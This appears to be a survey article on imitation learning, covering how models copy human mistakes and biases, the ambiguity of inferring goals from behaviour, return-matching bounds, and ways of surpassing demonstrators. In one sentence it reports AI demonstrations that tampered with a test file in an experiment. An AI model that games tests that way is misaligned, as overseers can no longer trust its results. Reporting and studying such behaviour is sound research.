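A model that perfectly imitates people matches their error rate on each prompt separately. If 60% of people get a question wrong, the model also gets it wrong 60% of the time, however well it does on other questions. The prompt can also change the error rate by revealing something about the writer. Suppose 20% of programmers are careless and put a bug in half of their functions, while the rest put one in 10% of theirs. A programmer who has just written a buggy function has a 56% chance of being careless, so their next function has a 32% chance of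 containing a bug. After a clean function, that chance is 15%. The model would therefore write bugs more than twice as often after buggy code as after clean code.

Until it matches the human data exactly, a model trained adversarially may leave out rare mistakes, because the reverse KL penalises omissions only lightly. Supervised copying minimises the forward KL, which penalises them much more heavily.

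The kind of mistake also matters. Some mistakes are random slips, as when a person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 writes 54. Slips differ from person to person, so combining many people's answers removes many of them. Biases and false beliefs push many people in the same direction, so more data only makes the error look better established. In other cases, people do what they intended, but the aim is bad. A fraudster's email may contain no slip or false belief, and the AI demonstrations that tampered with a test file in Damani and colleagues' third experiment worked as intended. A discriminator compares frequencies, so it rewards all three kinds alike.

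### What language models have copied

The best-known early evidence comes from models trained to predict text. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They tested GPT-3 and several smaller models. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Many of the false answers repeated popular misconceptions, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues say this is to be expected if models learn falsehoods from their training text, because larger models fit that text more closely.

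The best model was wrong much more often than the people were, 42% of the time compared with 6%. One likely reason is that text from the web isn't a sample of people's answers to questions. A myth can appear in stories, jokes and advertisements far more often than anyone would seriously defend it.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes a similar effect in Codex, an OpenAI model trained to predict computer code. Even when instructed to write correct code, Codex produced more bugs if the prompt contained subtly buggy code than if it contained good code. The paper calls this misalignment, since the model could evidently do better. It considers it unlikely that unfamiliar input simply confused the model, because the bugs were of kinds common on GitHub, where the training code came from.

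Later measurements suggest that imitation is only part of the explanation. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports on four models that had to complete partly written functions. They succeeded on 41.1% to 54.9% of the functions when the given code was clean, but on only 0.5% to 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. This drop is far larger than the one in the example with careless programmers. With no code to start from, the models succeeded on 3.9% to 9.3%. The paper suggests that the models couldn't work around the bug, probably because good code rarely contains such workarounds. That would be a lack of skill, which more training can fix without changing what the model imitates.

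Training done after text prediction did not remove the problem in the models of the time. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) covers seven models, including versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI had trained further. On code with a history of bugs, the models wrote correct and buggy completions about equally often. GPT-4 was right 12.27% of the time on this code, compared with 29.85% on ordinary code. Of the bugs the models produced, 44.44% were identical to ones programmers had made before. Current models program much better, so these rates are out of date, but exact repetition of old bugs is hard to explain except as copying.

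Text prediction can even exaggerate mistakes. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models generated bugs more often than the fixes, even though the bugs were less common in their training data. The test used bugs that people had eventually noticed and fixed, which may make the models look worse than they are. The fixed code also scored better on one measure based on the models' own probabilities, although the models often went on to write the buggy version.

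### Biases, and models built to have them

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured 32 cognitive biases in language models to find out where the biases come from. The researchers fine-tuned the same pretrained models several times with different random seeds, and separately compared the influence of the instruction data with that of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining was the main cause, and random variation between runs made a small difference.

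Evidence is mixed on whether later training helps. In the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), all the models tended to choose the first answer in a list, but those trained to follow instructions did so less. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reviews evidence that such training reduces overt social biases but leaves covert ones, which grow as models get larger. It also argues that training on human preferences may spread bias, and reports that models often exaggerate human biases.

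A model can also acquire a bias that the people in its data didn't have. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told ChatGPT-4o and Qwen how other people had behaved, in cases where the behaviour clearly revealed nothing about those people's preferences. The models still treated it as a reason to choose the same thing. Yechiam and Tarabeih also suggest that models copy biased behaviour from texts that correctly describe it as biased, so a scientific paper about a bias can help cause it. If so, removing mistaken people from the data would not be enough to prevent these biases.

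In some projects, researchers want the model to learn human mistakes. *Centaur* (2024) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to simulate participants in psychology experiments, using text records of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The model predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did, which it could hardly have done without predicting many of those people's mistakes. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects on theoretical grounds to drawing broad conclusions about the human mind from this success, and calls for closer examination of the training data.

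*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) repeats the approach with smaller models, trained to predict only the participants' responses, not the instructions around them. It also cites a finding that the usual training after text prediction makes models of all families and sizes match human behaviour less well. This is a defect in a model meant to simulate a person, though it may be an advantage in a helpful assistant.

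None of these language models trained against a discriminator. They all started from text prediction, and some were then trained further on instructions or preferences. Text prediction and adversarial training are both optimized by matching the data exactly, so a perfect version of either would copy the same mistakes, but these studies don't show how much an imperfect discriminator would let through. More direct evidence comes from simulated robots. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (*Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, 2019) gave GAIL equal amounts of data from three AI policies, one fully trained and two only partly trained. The resulting policy performed well below the best demonstrator.

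### One behaviour, many goals

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out people's goals from their behavior. If it succeeded, an AI could pursue those goals without copying people's mistakes. The soft-optimal model allows for slips, but under it, a mistake that people make consistently counts as something they want.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Most of us would say that she wanted to finish on time and misjudged the work. There are other explanations:

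- She wanted precisely what happened, late nights and missed deadline included, and pursued it perfectly.
- She wanted the opposite of everything she did and got every single choice wrong.
- She wanted nothing at all and followed a fixed rule that happens to produce these actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turn this into a general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases. Only the behaviour is observable. Some planner connects any reward function to any behaviour, since a planner may ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

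The perfect pursuer of odd goals has a reward function that gives 1 to whatever action the person takes and 0 to every other action, and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The perfect avoider has the negative of that reward function and a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, so it behaves in the same way.

More observation doesn't help here, although watching the person in a second environment can resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that we already know what she would do in every situation, and all the explanations predict the same behavior. Yet the explanations differ so much that an AI that adopts the wrong one may work directly against her.

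#### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

A program for the simplest pair that explains the behaviour, whatever that pair is, needs only a short addition to work out the behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. Another short addition turns the behaviour into any of the odd explanations above, for example by giving a reward of 1 to each action the person takes. So the odd explanations are never much longer than the simplest one.

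The second step is to argue that the explanation we would accept is much longer. It has to specify how strong each bias is, which can be complicated. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and they seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and the same person may change her mind depending on how the question is worded. Armstrong and Mindermann present this step as a conjecture.

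The second step is weaker. The sensible explanation is long, but the alternatives may be just as long or longer, because human behaviour is complicated and every explanation has to reproduce all of it. The shortest program that behaves like a person may contain something like goals and a flawed method of pursuing them. The odd explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, and a slight difference can be decisive. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, as is standard, then 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. The same argument would also suggest that simplicity is useless in physics, because a law that lists every event would "explain" the history of the universe, but few people draw that conclusion.

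This objection doesn't rule out a more plausible version of the perfect avoider, in which the student wants the opposite of everything in the ordinary explanation and her planner reverses those wants, so her behaviour is the same. A program that looks for high scores is about as long as one that looks for low scores, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer one sign over the other. The shortest program for human behaviour may well not divide into goals and planning at all, in which case somebody has to decide which parts of it count as what the person wants.

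Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, because they routinely judge one another's aims and mistakes and often agree.

### Supplying what the behaviour leaves out

One reply is to correct for biases that psychologists have identified. If people generally underestimate how long tasks take, we can infer that the student wanted to be on time. But this can go wrong if we choose the wrong bias. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that attributes her behaviour to an excessive love of immediate rewards. It might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete the paper so that she can enjoy writing it again.

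They tested whether a neural network could learn the planner instead. Their simulated demonstrators moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were optimal, some short-sighted, some too confident or too cautious, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Each also had a noisy version. In one method, they first trained the network on 7,000 tasks where it was given the demonstrator's goals, so that it could learn how she turned goals into actions. They then used it to infer her goals in 1,000 other tasks. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning on the inferred goals, averaged over 12 kinds of demonstrator.

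| Model of the demonstrator | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned without known goals, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Assumed to be soft-optimal | 79.7% |
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Learned without known goals, starting from nothing | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. With no information about either the goals or the planner, the method learned almost nothing useful. It worked when it started from an optimal planner, which amounts to assuming that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want.

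Shah and colleagues were less optimistic than the table suggests, because a neural network is a poor substitute for exact planning. An exact model of an optimal demonstrator earned 87.5% to 98.9% on the demonstrators without noise, even though most of them had a bias, while the network that had learned from known goals earned 81.0% to 91.8%. On noisy demonstrators, the exact model sometimes earned only 8.7%, while the network never fell below 79.2%. The network's flexibility therefore seems to have been worth the lower scores without noise, at least when nobody knew how noisy the demonstrator was. The results also depended on the demonstrator having the same biases in every task, which may not be true of real people.

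#### When a bias is informative

A bias can even make someone's goals easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic and gave her one of four possible sets of preferences. When she planned seven steps ahead, she drove much the same way whatever she preferred, so her driving revealed almost nothing about her preferences. When she planned only three steps ahead, a strong preference for speed made her overtake by going off the road. Watching her then gave about as much information as ruling out two of the four sets.

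Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in small random environments. Given enough data, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they tried could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality. This works only if the observer has the right model of the irrationality. Treating a biased person as soft-optimal could be worse than ignoring her behaviour altogether. But knowing only that the driver was short-sighted, and not by how much, was often enough to do far better than assuming soft-optimality. All of the demonstrators were simulated because the researchers needed to know their true goals.

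### How wrong can the model of the person be?

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of how people make decisions, so it matters a lot how fast small errors in the model grow. Two groups have studied this and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if we are even slightly wrong about a person's discount factor or about what her actions lead to, we can't guarantee that the reward function we infer will be less than 0.5 from hers, a distance they describe as very large. Only mistakes about how randomly she acts are harmless.

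The woman with the two rooms shows how this can happen. She earns 1 for each step she stays in B, and her discount factor is 0.9, but suppose we think it is 0.89. If we also know that staying in A and returning to it are worth nothing to her, the mistake hardly matters, because the same calculation as before gives a reward of 1.01 instead of 1 for staying in B.

Without that knowledge, we can add a potential shaping term that cancels out at a discount factor of 0.89. One such term changes the inferred rewards to 178 for entering B, −21 for staying there and −200 for leaving. For someone with that discount factor, these rewards would produce exactly the behaviour we observed. But if we give them to an agent with the woman's real discount factor, entering B and staying there is worth 178 − 189, or −11, so the agent does better to stay in A, although the woman prefers B.

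Skalse and Abate also show that an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can correspond to a large change in the inferred reward. A person who picks tea over coffee 50.1% of the time and one who picks it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically, but their preferences are opposite. Mistaking one preference for the other is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale, which doesn't measure how strong a preference is, even though serving the wrong drink to someone who barely cares does little harm.

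Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too prove that a tiny error in the model of the person can ruin the inference in the worst case, but their example requires the person to be biased at exactly the actions that appear in the data. Under a further condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Roughly, the condition is that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues constructed a simple navigation problem that violates even this mild-sounding condition.

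Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on real people, which is rare in this literature. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to copy them, then inferred the pad's position using models that ranged from a near-optimal player to this copy. The error shrank as the model got closer to the human players.

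Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and measure distance between reward functions in a way that can be misleading. This explains much of the disagreement. In Lunar Lander, the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, a single number, so there was no shaping term to get wrong. Similarly, in the two-room example, the error is harmless when we know some of the rewards and disastrous when we don't. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one remains among them. It is much harder to write down such a restriction for everything a person values than for the position of a landing pad.

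### Marking the better demonstrations

Practical methods mostly ask somebody which demonstrations are good instead of inferring the demonstrator's psychology. Wu and colleagues use *confidence scores*, which estimate the probability that each recorded step came from an optimal policy. They point out that judging how well a task was done is often easier than doing it. Professional basketball teams lose the ball about 14 times per game, and a fan who could never play at that level can still recognise many of the mistakes.

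GAIL can weight each demonstration in proportion to its confidence score. In the typo example, suppose a reviewer scores wrong answers 0 and all others 1. The weighted data then contain only correct answers, in the same proportions that a verifier produced. But if the reviewer shares the misconception behind half of the wrong answers and scores those 1, 11% of the weighted data are still wrong.

Scoring every demonstration would be expensive, so one of Wu and colleagues' two methods trains a classifier on a few scores and uses it to predict the rest. The other adds low-quality demonstrations to the policy's own output and has the discriminator compare this mixture with the full set of demonstrations. Both sides then contain low-quality behavior, so the policy has to produce the good behavior to make them match. With scores for 20% of the data, both methods clearly beat GAIL, and the second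 came close to the best demonstrator on four tasks. Both also worked well when the scores were noisy, but the noise was random and the scores came from a classifier trained on the demonstrations. A human reviewer's errors would probably run in a consistent direction, as in the example with the misconception.

Some methods don't need scores. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) describes one, WGAIL, which calculates a weight for each demonstration from the discriminator and the policy. If D is the probability that a sample came from the policy, as in Ho and Ermon's paper, the formula gives more weight to actions common among the demonstrators. This is sensible if the mistakes are scattered, but it would reinforce a mistake that most people make. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) learns the weights by checking how well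 the resulting policy performs. That requires a separate measure of quality, and the method still needs some demonstrations worth learning from.

Filtering is a cruder version of the same idea, since it gives some demonstrations a weight of zero. For example, running unit tests on human repairs before training would remove the ones that don't work and add the same information as a verifier. Rankings record which of two demonstrations is better but not how good either is, so people can supply them even when they can't put a number on quality.

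These labels can also deal with bad aims, which inference from behaviour cannot. An AI that inferred a fraudster's goal perfectly and left out his mistakes would be a more effective fraudster. A reviewer can reject the fraudster's emails because they are meant to defraud people. Someone then has to decide whose judgement counts, and Hong and colleagues note that reward learning in general doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

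People can label preferences, choosing the better of two outputs, for the model's own answers as well as for demonstrations. These labels add information that no amount of imitation data contains, because a person can prefer a correct answer that few people would have written. But a person who believes a myth will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, so correcting a common false belief requires labellers who know it is false or a check that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion.

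## Whether imitation stops at human level

Without labels or checks of this kind, a policy that imitates people perfectly does exactly as well as they do. This is true whatever the people wanted, because a policy's occupancy measure determines its total reward.

### The case for a ceiling

If γ is the discount factor, multiplying a policy's occupancy measure by 1 − γ makes its entries sum to one. Call the result ρ. A policy's expected total reward, or *return*, is then

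return = (sum of ρ × r) / (1 − γ),

where r is the reward for a combination of situation and action, and the sum runs over all combinations. As Ho and Ermon note, this works for any reward function. If the policy's ρ equals the human one, the two returns are equal under every reward function defined on those situations and actions.

Now suppose that the match is only partial and that the total variation between the two distributions is e. Subtracting one return from the other gives

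difference in return = (sum of (ρ_policy − ρ_human) × r) / (1 − γ).

If every reward lies between −r_max and r_max, the size of this sum is at most r_max times the sum of the absolute differences in ρ. Total variation is half the sum of those differences, so the returns differ by at most

2 × r_max × e / (1 − γ).

*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) gives this short proof. Returns lie between −r_max/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ), so the policy can gain or lose at most a fraction e of that range. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves the version for rewards between 0 and r_max, which halves both the range and the bound.

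The bound works in both directions, so when e is zero, the policy serves every human goal, including a fraudster's, exactly as well as the demonstrators did.

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) has an example that shows how tight the bound is. A demonstrator makes a single choice at the start. One option gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other gives −1. She picks the good option 90% of the time, so her average total reward is 79.2 if the discount factor γ is 0.99. A policy that picks it 85% of the time averages 69.3. With e at 0.05, the bound allows a difference of 10, and the actual difference is 9.9. But a policy that picked the good option 95% of the time would be just as far from the demonstrator and would average 89.1. An imperfect imitator can therefore do better than the person it imitates, but training it to imitate doesn't favor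 errors in that direction.

GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of total variation. Even a divergence of 0.01, out of a possible 0.69, allows an e of up to 0.14, or 14% of the range of returns. For a given divergence, Xu and colleagues' bound for GAIL grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), a measure of how far ahead the task extends. Their bound for behavioural cloning grows with the square of this measure.

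A policy that matches a demonstrator's distribution also matches her reward, but *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) stresses that the converse is false. If a question has many good answers and she always gives the same one, a policy that always gives a different good answer does as well as she does, although a discriminator could tell them apart every time. The human-level ceiling therefore applies to policies that match the distribution of human data, and every way of exceeding it relaxes some part of that condition.

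### Errors that cancel out

A policy trained on many people's behaviour has to match their combined behaviour. If half the games in a chess collection come from strong players and half from weak ones, an exact imitator plays at the average level of the two groups. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that when every expert in a group is equally likely to supply the answer to each question, a model that reproduces their answers in the right proportions can't score higher than the best of them.

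Changing how the trained model picks its output gets past this limit. *Temperature* is a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned, and near 0, it almost always picks its most probable output. Near 0, even a perfectly trained model no longer matches people, because it gives the answer that would win a vote among them.

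To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a chess website. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models received only the moves, as text, with no board, rules or player ratings. The researchers then measured each model's rating in 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

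At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% of the points against one rated 1000. The third model did not outperform the players it had learned from, and at a temperature of 1 none of the models did, as the theory predicts.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In games by the weakest model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points for an average move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This is what we would expect if weak players mostly play sensible moves and occasionally blunder, each in a different way. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. The stronger players'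 moves also varied less in common positions, so there was less variation for a vote to remove.

Whether voting helps depends on how the mistakes are spread. Suppose 40% of people answer a question correctly. If the other 60% are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 6%, and a model that imitates these people is always right at zero temperature, because it picks the most common answer. If the other 60% share one misconception, the model always repeats it.

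In language, the most probable text can be a mistake when correct answers have many wordings and a common mistake has only one. Chess doesn't have this problem because each move has only one name. For text, counting how often the model gives each answer, however it is worded, would be safer than picking the most probable wording. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that low temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, where the answers are short.

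In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with simulated writers who described a world of fictional people and places. Each writer knew only 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the rest. A small language model trained on 100 such writers got over 80% of the facts right when it always chose its most probable answer. When it sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

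#### When the best-informed people write the most

Abreu and colleagues also examine a case in which an imitator can outperform each expert without a change of temperature. Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but lawyers write more about law than doctors do. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 90% of the text about law and the doctor writes 90% of the text about medicine, a perfect imitator of their combined text scores 84%.

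This doesn't contradict the return-matching bound, because the imitator does exactly as well as the text it learned from, and that text is better than either author. "Human level" can therefore mean the level of a whole literature, which no single person reaches. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, models became highly accurate even when each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough writers and they mostly kept to what they knew.

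A third possibility concerns questions that nobody in the data could answer. One writer may know which country a person comes from, and another may know that country's capital. A model that has learned both facts might name the capital of the person's country, though neither writer could. The argument for a ceiling doesn't apply here, because it compares the model with people only in situations those people encountered. Whether the model succeeds depends on how it generalises.

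Zhang and colleagues say their chess result shows that a model can remove errors, but gives no evidence that it can find solutions a human expert couldn't. A vote can only choose a move that some players already make.

### Learning which way is better

Ranking demonstrations adds information that the demonstrations alone don't contain. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used rankings to train policies that could beat every demonstration. Their method, T-REX, drops the assumption that the policy should match the demonstrations.

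T-REX trains a neural network to give each situation a reward. The rewards in a recording add up to a score R, and the network treats the probability that recording B is better than recording A as

exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

Training adjusts the rewards to make the known rankings as probable as possible, mostly using short clips of the recordings. Ordinary reinforcement learning then searches for a policy with a high total reward. Suppose a robot walks 10 metres in the worst recording, 20 in the next and 30 in the best. A reward for each metre fits this ranking, and it would score a walk of 100 metres above all three.

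In tests on eight Atari video games, T-REX received 12 demonstrations per game from AI agents at different stages of training, ranked by their true scores. It beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The table gives results for five games.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.28 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
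| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |

GAIL failed to imitate the demonstrators, so its scores are little evidence of whether imitation stops at human level. The failures of T-REX are more informative. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning ones, presumably because better demonstrations also lasted longer. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly, but the policy happened to find a trick, absent from the demonstrations, for scoring points repeatedly. A learned reward that correctly ranks mediocre play can thus stop matching the true reward once the policy leaves that range.

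When trained on recordings of novice human players, still ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best human demonstration in three of five games. Brown and colleagues also paid workers to rank the AI agents' demonstrations from videos. The workers' rankings agreed with the true scores in only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX trained on them still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. People who can recognise better play can therefore help train a policy that outplays its demonstrators, even if they sometimes misjudge which play is better.

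A successor, Self-Supervised Reward Regression, produces its own rankings by adding noise to the demonstrator's behaviour and treating noisier versions as worse (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*). No one has to rank the recordings, but the method won't help if the demonstrator's mistakes are systematic, because adding noise then sometimes improves the behaviour.

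### Optimising an inferred reward

Li and colleagues studied people whose equipment limits their performance. Someone who moves a robot arm with a joystick may have to switch modes to control different joints, so the recordings contain slow, separate movements that the arm itself doesn't need. A policy that matches these recordings is as slow as the person.

Li and colleagues' method trains the policy to reach the same goal as the person without having to copy her route. It scores each situation in a recording, with lower scores for situations further in time from the goal. With a decay factor of 0.9, the goal scores 1 and a situation three steps earlier scores 0.73. The policy earns a reward whenever its score rises. An earlier version of the method discouraged shortcuts because it gave situations the person never reached scores near zero. Li and colleagues instead look for two situations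 in the policy's own attempt that have reliable scores, and fill in the scores between them.

On a real robot arm, the policy took 12 seconds to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, while plain copying took 100 seconds. The method assumes that the end of each recording is what the person wanted and that how she got there didn't matter. If she moved slowly to avoid spilling something, the faster policy would be worse.

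Inferring a reward from demonstrations doesn't always let a policy outperform the demonstrator. If the inferred reward is the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, maximising it produces their most common action. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), a DeepMind paper, gives the example of a talented Go player. If the inferred reward can depend only on who wins, it will favour winning, and a policy can then learn by trial and error how to win from positions the player never faced. Restricting the reward to wins already specifies much of the goal. Similarly, a damaged robot learned to crawl in a way that no demonstration contained, using a reward recovered by AIRL, but only after the researchers had restricted what the reward could depend on.

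An imitator may also outscore the demonstrator for reasons that have little to do with her goals. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations to an imitation reward. The paper acknowledges that its results depend partly on tasks in which seeking novelty itself raises the score. GAIL's bonus for staying alive had a similar effect on walking robots.

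With a verifier, training no longer assumes that demonstrations are the only evidence of what is good. VARL multiplies the verifier's score by the discriminator's, which lets the model exceed human accuracy. For example, it can be right every time on a problem that people solve one time in ten. But if the discriminator is perfect, a correct solution that no person would write gets a discriminator score of zero and therefore no reward. Using the verifier's score alone removes this limit, but then nothing in the reward favours writing that people would recognise.

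### The same task with and without a reward

DeepMind's work on interactive agents allows a fairly direct comparison between imitation and later reward training. The agents controlled a figure in a simulated house, where people typed instructions and questions such as "Lift the boat" or "What colour is the chest?". The agents learned from recordings of pairs of people, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out.

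*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* described the first version, which combined cloning with a GAIL discriminator. One simple task was to put a named object on a bed. With over 40,000 recordings of people succeeding at it, an agent learned nothing from the discriminator's reward alone, and an agent trained only by cloning seemed to put objects on the bed at random. Combining the two methods worked much better. In the full setting, agents trained with the discriminator were worse than cloned agents at predicting a person's next movement but completed more test tasks, so predicting each action well evidently does not guarantee reaching the same outcomes as people.

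The 2021 version relied on cloning, with an extra task to help the agent connect words and images. *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) reports that people judged the agent successful in over 70% of live interactions, which was 75% of the human success rate.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) then added a reward to imitation. People watched recordings and marked the moments when the agent made progress or went wrong, making about 5.1 million marks. A model learned to predict these judgements, and the agent trained with the predictions as its reward while it continued to clone human behaviour. It succeeded in 89% of live interactions, which is about 93% of the human rate.

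In this work's task of placing one object next to another, cloning stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, while adding the reward roughly doubled the success rate. The agent trained with the reward also beat a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters, so model size wasn't the main obstacle.

For tower building, DeepMind's team repeated the cycle, collecting new interactions and judgements with the improved agent. *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the success rates.

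| Builder | Success rate | Relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained by imitation | 28% | 46% |
| After one round of reward training | 57% | 93% |
| People | 61% | 100% |
| After two rounds of reward training | 72% | 118% |

Most of the gain in the first row could also have come from better imitation, because the agent started far below the 61% success rate that a perfect imitator would have had at building towers. Only the rise from 61% to 72% goes beyond what exact imitation allows. That rise came with fresh human judgements, on one task, and preliminary experiments on naming objects were less encouraging.

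The reward also had to come from people's judgements. Agents trained with programmed rewards for six simple test tasks did well on those tasks, but poorly when people gave them instructions of their own. A reward can raise a policy above human performance only on what the reward measures.

### Imitating people who have help

In his Arbital essay, Christiano also uses the idea of imitating a person with AI assistants to answer the objection that the person may not be very good at the task. For example, one AI could handle a robot's basic motions while a person decides which motions to combine. A second AI would then learn to do the whole task from recordings of the two working together. The return-matching bound still holds, but the demonstrator is now better than an unaided person.

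The improvement possible from further rounds depends on how many errors each round of imitation adds. Suppose the first AI gets 20% of answers wrong, a person helped by an AI makes half as many errors as that AI does alone, and each round of imitation adds two percentage points of error. The next four AIs then have error rates of 12%, 8%, 6% and 5%, and the rate never falls below 4%. If a person couldn't improve on the AI's work, each new AI would be worse than the last.

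### More work at the same level

The bound compares one policy with one demonstrator over the same number of steps. It ignores how long those steps take, unless time is part of the situation, and how many copies of the model are running. A model that writes exactly what a competent programmer would write, but 50 times as fast, does a year of her work in about a week. A thousand copies can attempt a thousand separate tasks at once.

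Making many attempts can also solve problems that one attempt usually doesn't. If people solve a problem on 2% of attempts, a perfect imitator that makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once. Something then has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when the task is to write a program that has good unit tests and hard when it is to write an essay on economic policy. Extra attempts don't help if no person would ever produce the solution, because the imitator wouldn't produce it either. An organisation of human-level workers could still achieve far more than any of its members, as human organisations do, but only if the work can be divided into parts its members can do.

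### Systems that combine these methods

Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that much of machine learning was already imitation. Translation systems copied human translators, and object-recognition systems copied the people who labelled the pictures. He expected the difficulty with scaling up such methods would be that they might stop working, so developers would replace or supplement them.

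Developers of language models did supplement them. Current systems first learn to predict human text and then train by reinforcement learning, often on problems with answers that a program can check. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, with the company's AI, Claude. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes computer checks that confirmed both this result and its extension to a wider family of functions. No human text contained these proofs, so a system that starts from imitation can later do what no person has done.

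These proofs don't test the ceiling on pure imitation, because almost none of the assumptions behind it held. Reinforcement learning had already moved the model away from the distribution of human text. The proof certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a verifier could reject any failed attempt. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) also quotes Alpöge describing how he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. A fair test would need a model trained only to match human work, sampled at a temperature of 1 and judged on its first answer. Its work would then need to be compared with everything people had written on the subject, rather than with any one person's ability.

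## What the trained system itself may be aiming at

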